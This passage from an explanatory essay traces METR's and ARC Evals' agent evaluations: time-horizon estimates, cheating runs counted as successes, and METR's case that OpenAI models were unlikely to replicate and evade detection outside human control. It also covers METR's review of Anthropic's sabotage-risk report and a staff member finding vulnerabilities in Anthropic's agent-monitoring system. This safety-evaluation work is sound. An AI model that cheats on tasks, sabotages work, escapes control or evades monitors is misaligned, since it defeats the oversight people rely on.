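METR looked for reasons why its estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes might be far too low. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting cheating runs as successes raised the original estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes. Both figures are well within METR's margin of error.

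METR also calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. It was about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks. This overstates what any one agent could do, because it uses the luckiest result on every task, but it shows that the test could still have registered a much better model.

ARC Evals had judged the agents it built in 2023, whereas METR also drew a conclusion about future models. Using its worst-case projection, it argued that any OpenAI model from the next six months was very unlikely to replicate and survive outside human control if it stayed on trend. METR thought even an agent with a 20-hour time horizon would fall short, because avoiding detection in the real world requires far more reliability than its tests do. So the safety conclusion could hold even if the forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes was too low.

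Elicitation still takes skilled people's time, which limits how thoroughly evaluators can do it. Starace notes that in the study that introduced time horizons, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others. METR treats the published values as reasonable lower bounds. Most other researchers are further behind, and an audit of 4,766 papers that Starace cites found that the typical paper tested models that were already well short of the frontier.

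Some of METR's recent work examines a developer's safeguards and the developer's own account of the risks. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to break part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. As models improve, evaluators will find it harder to argue that a model is safe just because it fails their tasks, so this kind of work will matter more.

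### The problem of hindsight

Warnings that came true are easy to find in old documents. ARC Evals hedged its statements about future agents with words such as "could" and "plausible", so they could hardly have turned out to be false. If agents had made no progress after 2023, the same statements would now look like routine scientific caution.

The evidence at the time was also mixed. Correcting mistakes by hand had helped little, and a translation tool hadn't improved Toolformer's translations. Researchers had been training agents to use websites since *World of Bits* in 2017, yet the agents of 2023 still failed at most web tasks. A sceptic could reasonably have expected slow progress.

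ARC Evals identified fine-tuning and support for tools as likely sources of better agents, and it had a person act as the browser because it expected that obstacle to disappear. In its own safety document, OpenAI named fine-tuning by ARC Evals as a necessary next step. The experiment would have required no knowledge from after 2023. *WebGPT* had already supplied a method, and the fine-tuning would have taken little compute compared with training GPT-4.

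This answers the objection only for the direction of change. Nothing ARC Evals wrote, and no method available to it, would have given a good estimate of how much agents would improve by 2026. The fine-tuning experiment might have narrowed the range, but OpenAI released GPT-4 before ARC Evals could run it. A year later, METR fine-tuned GPT-4, but only to rate possible actions, not to propose them.
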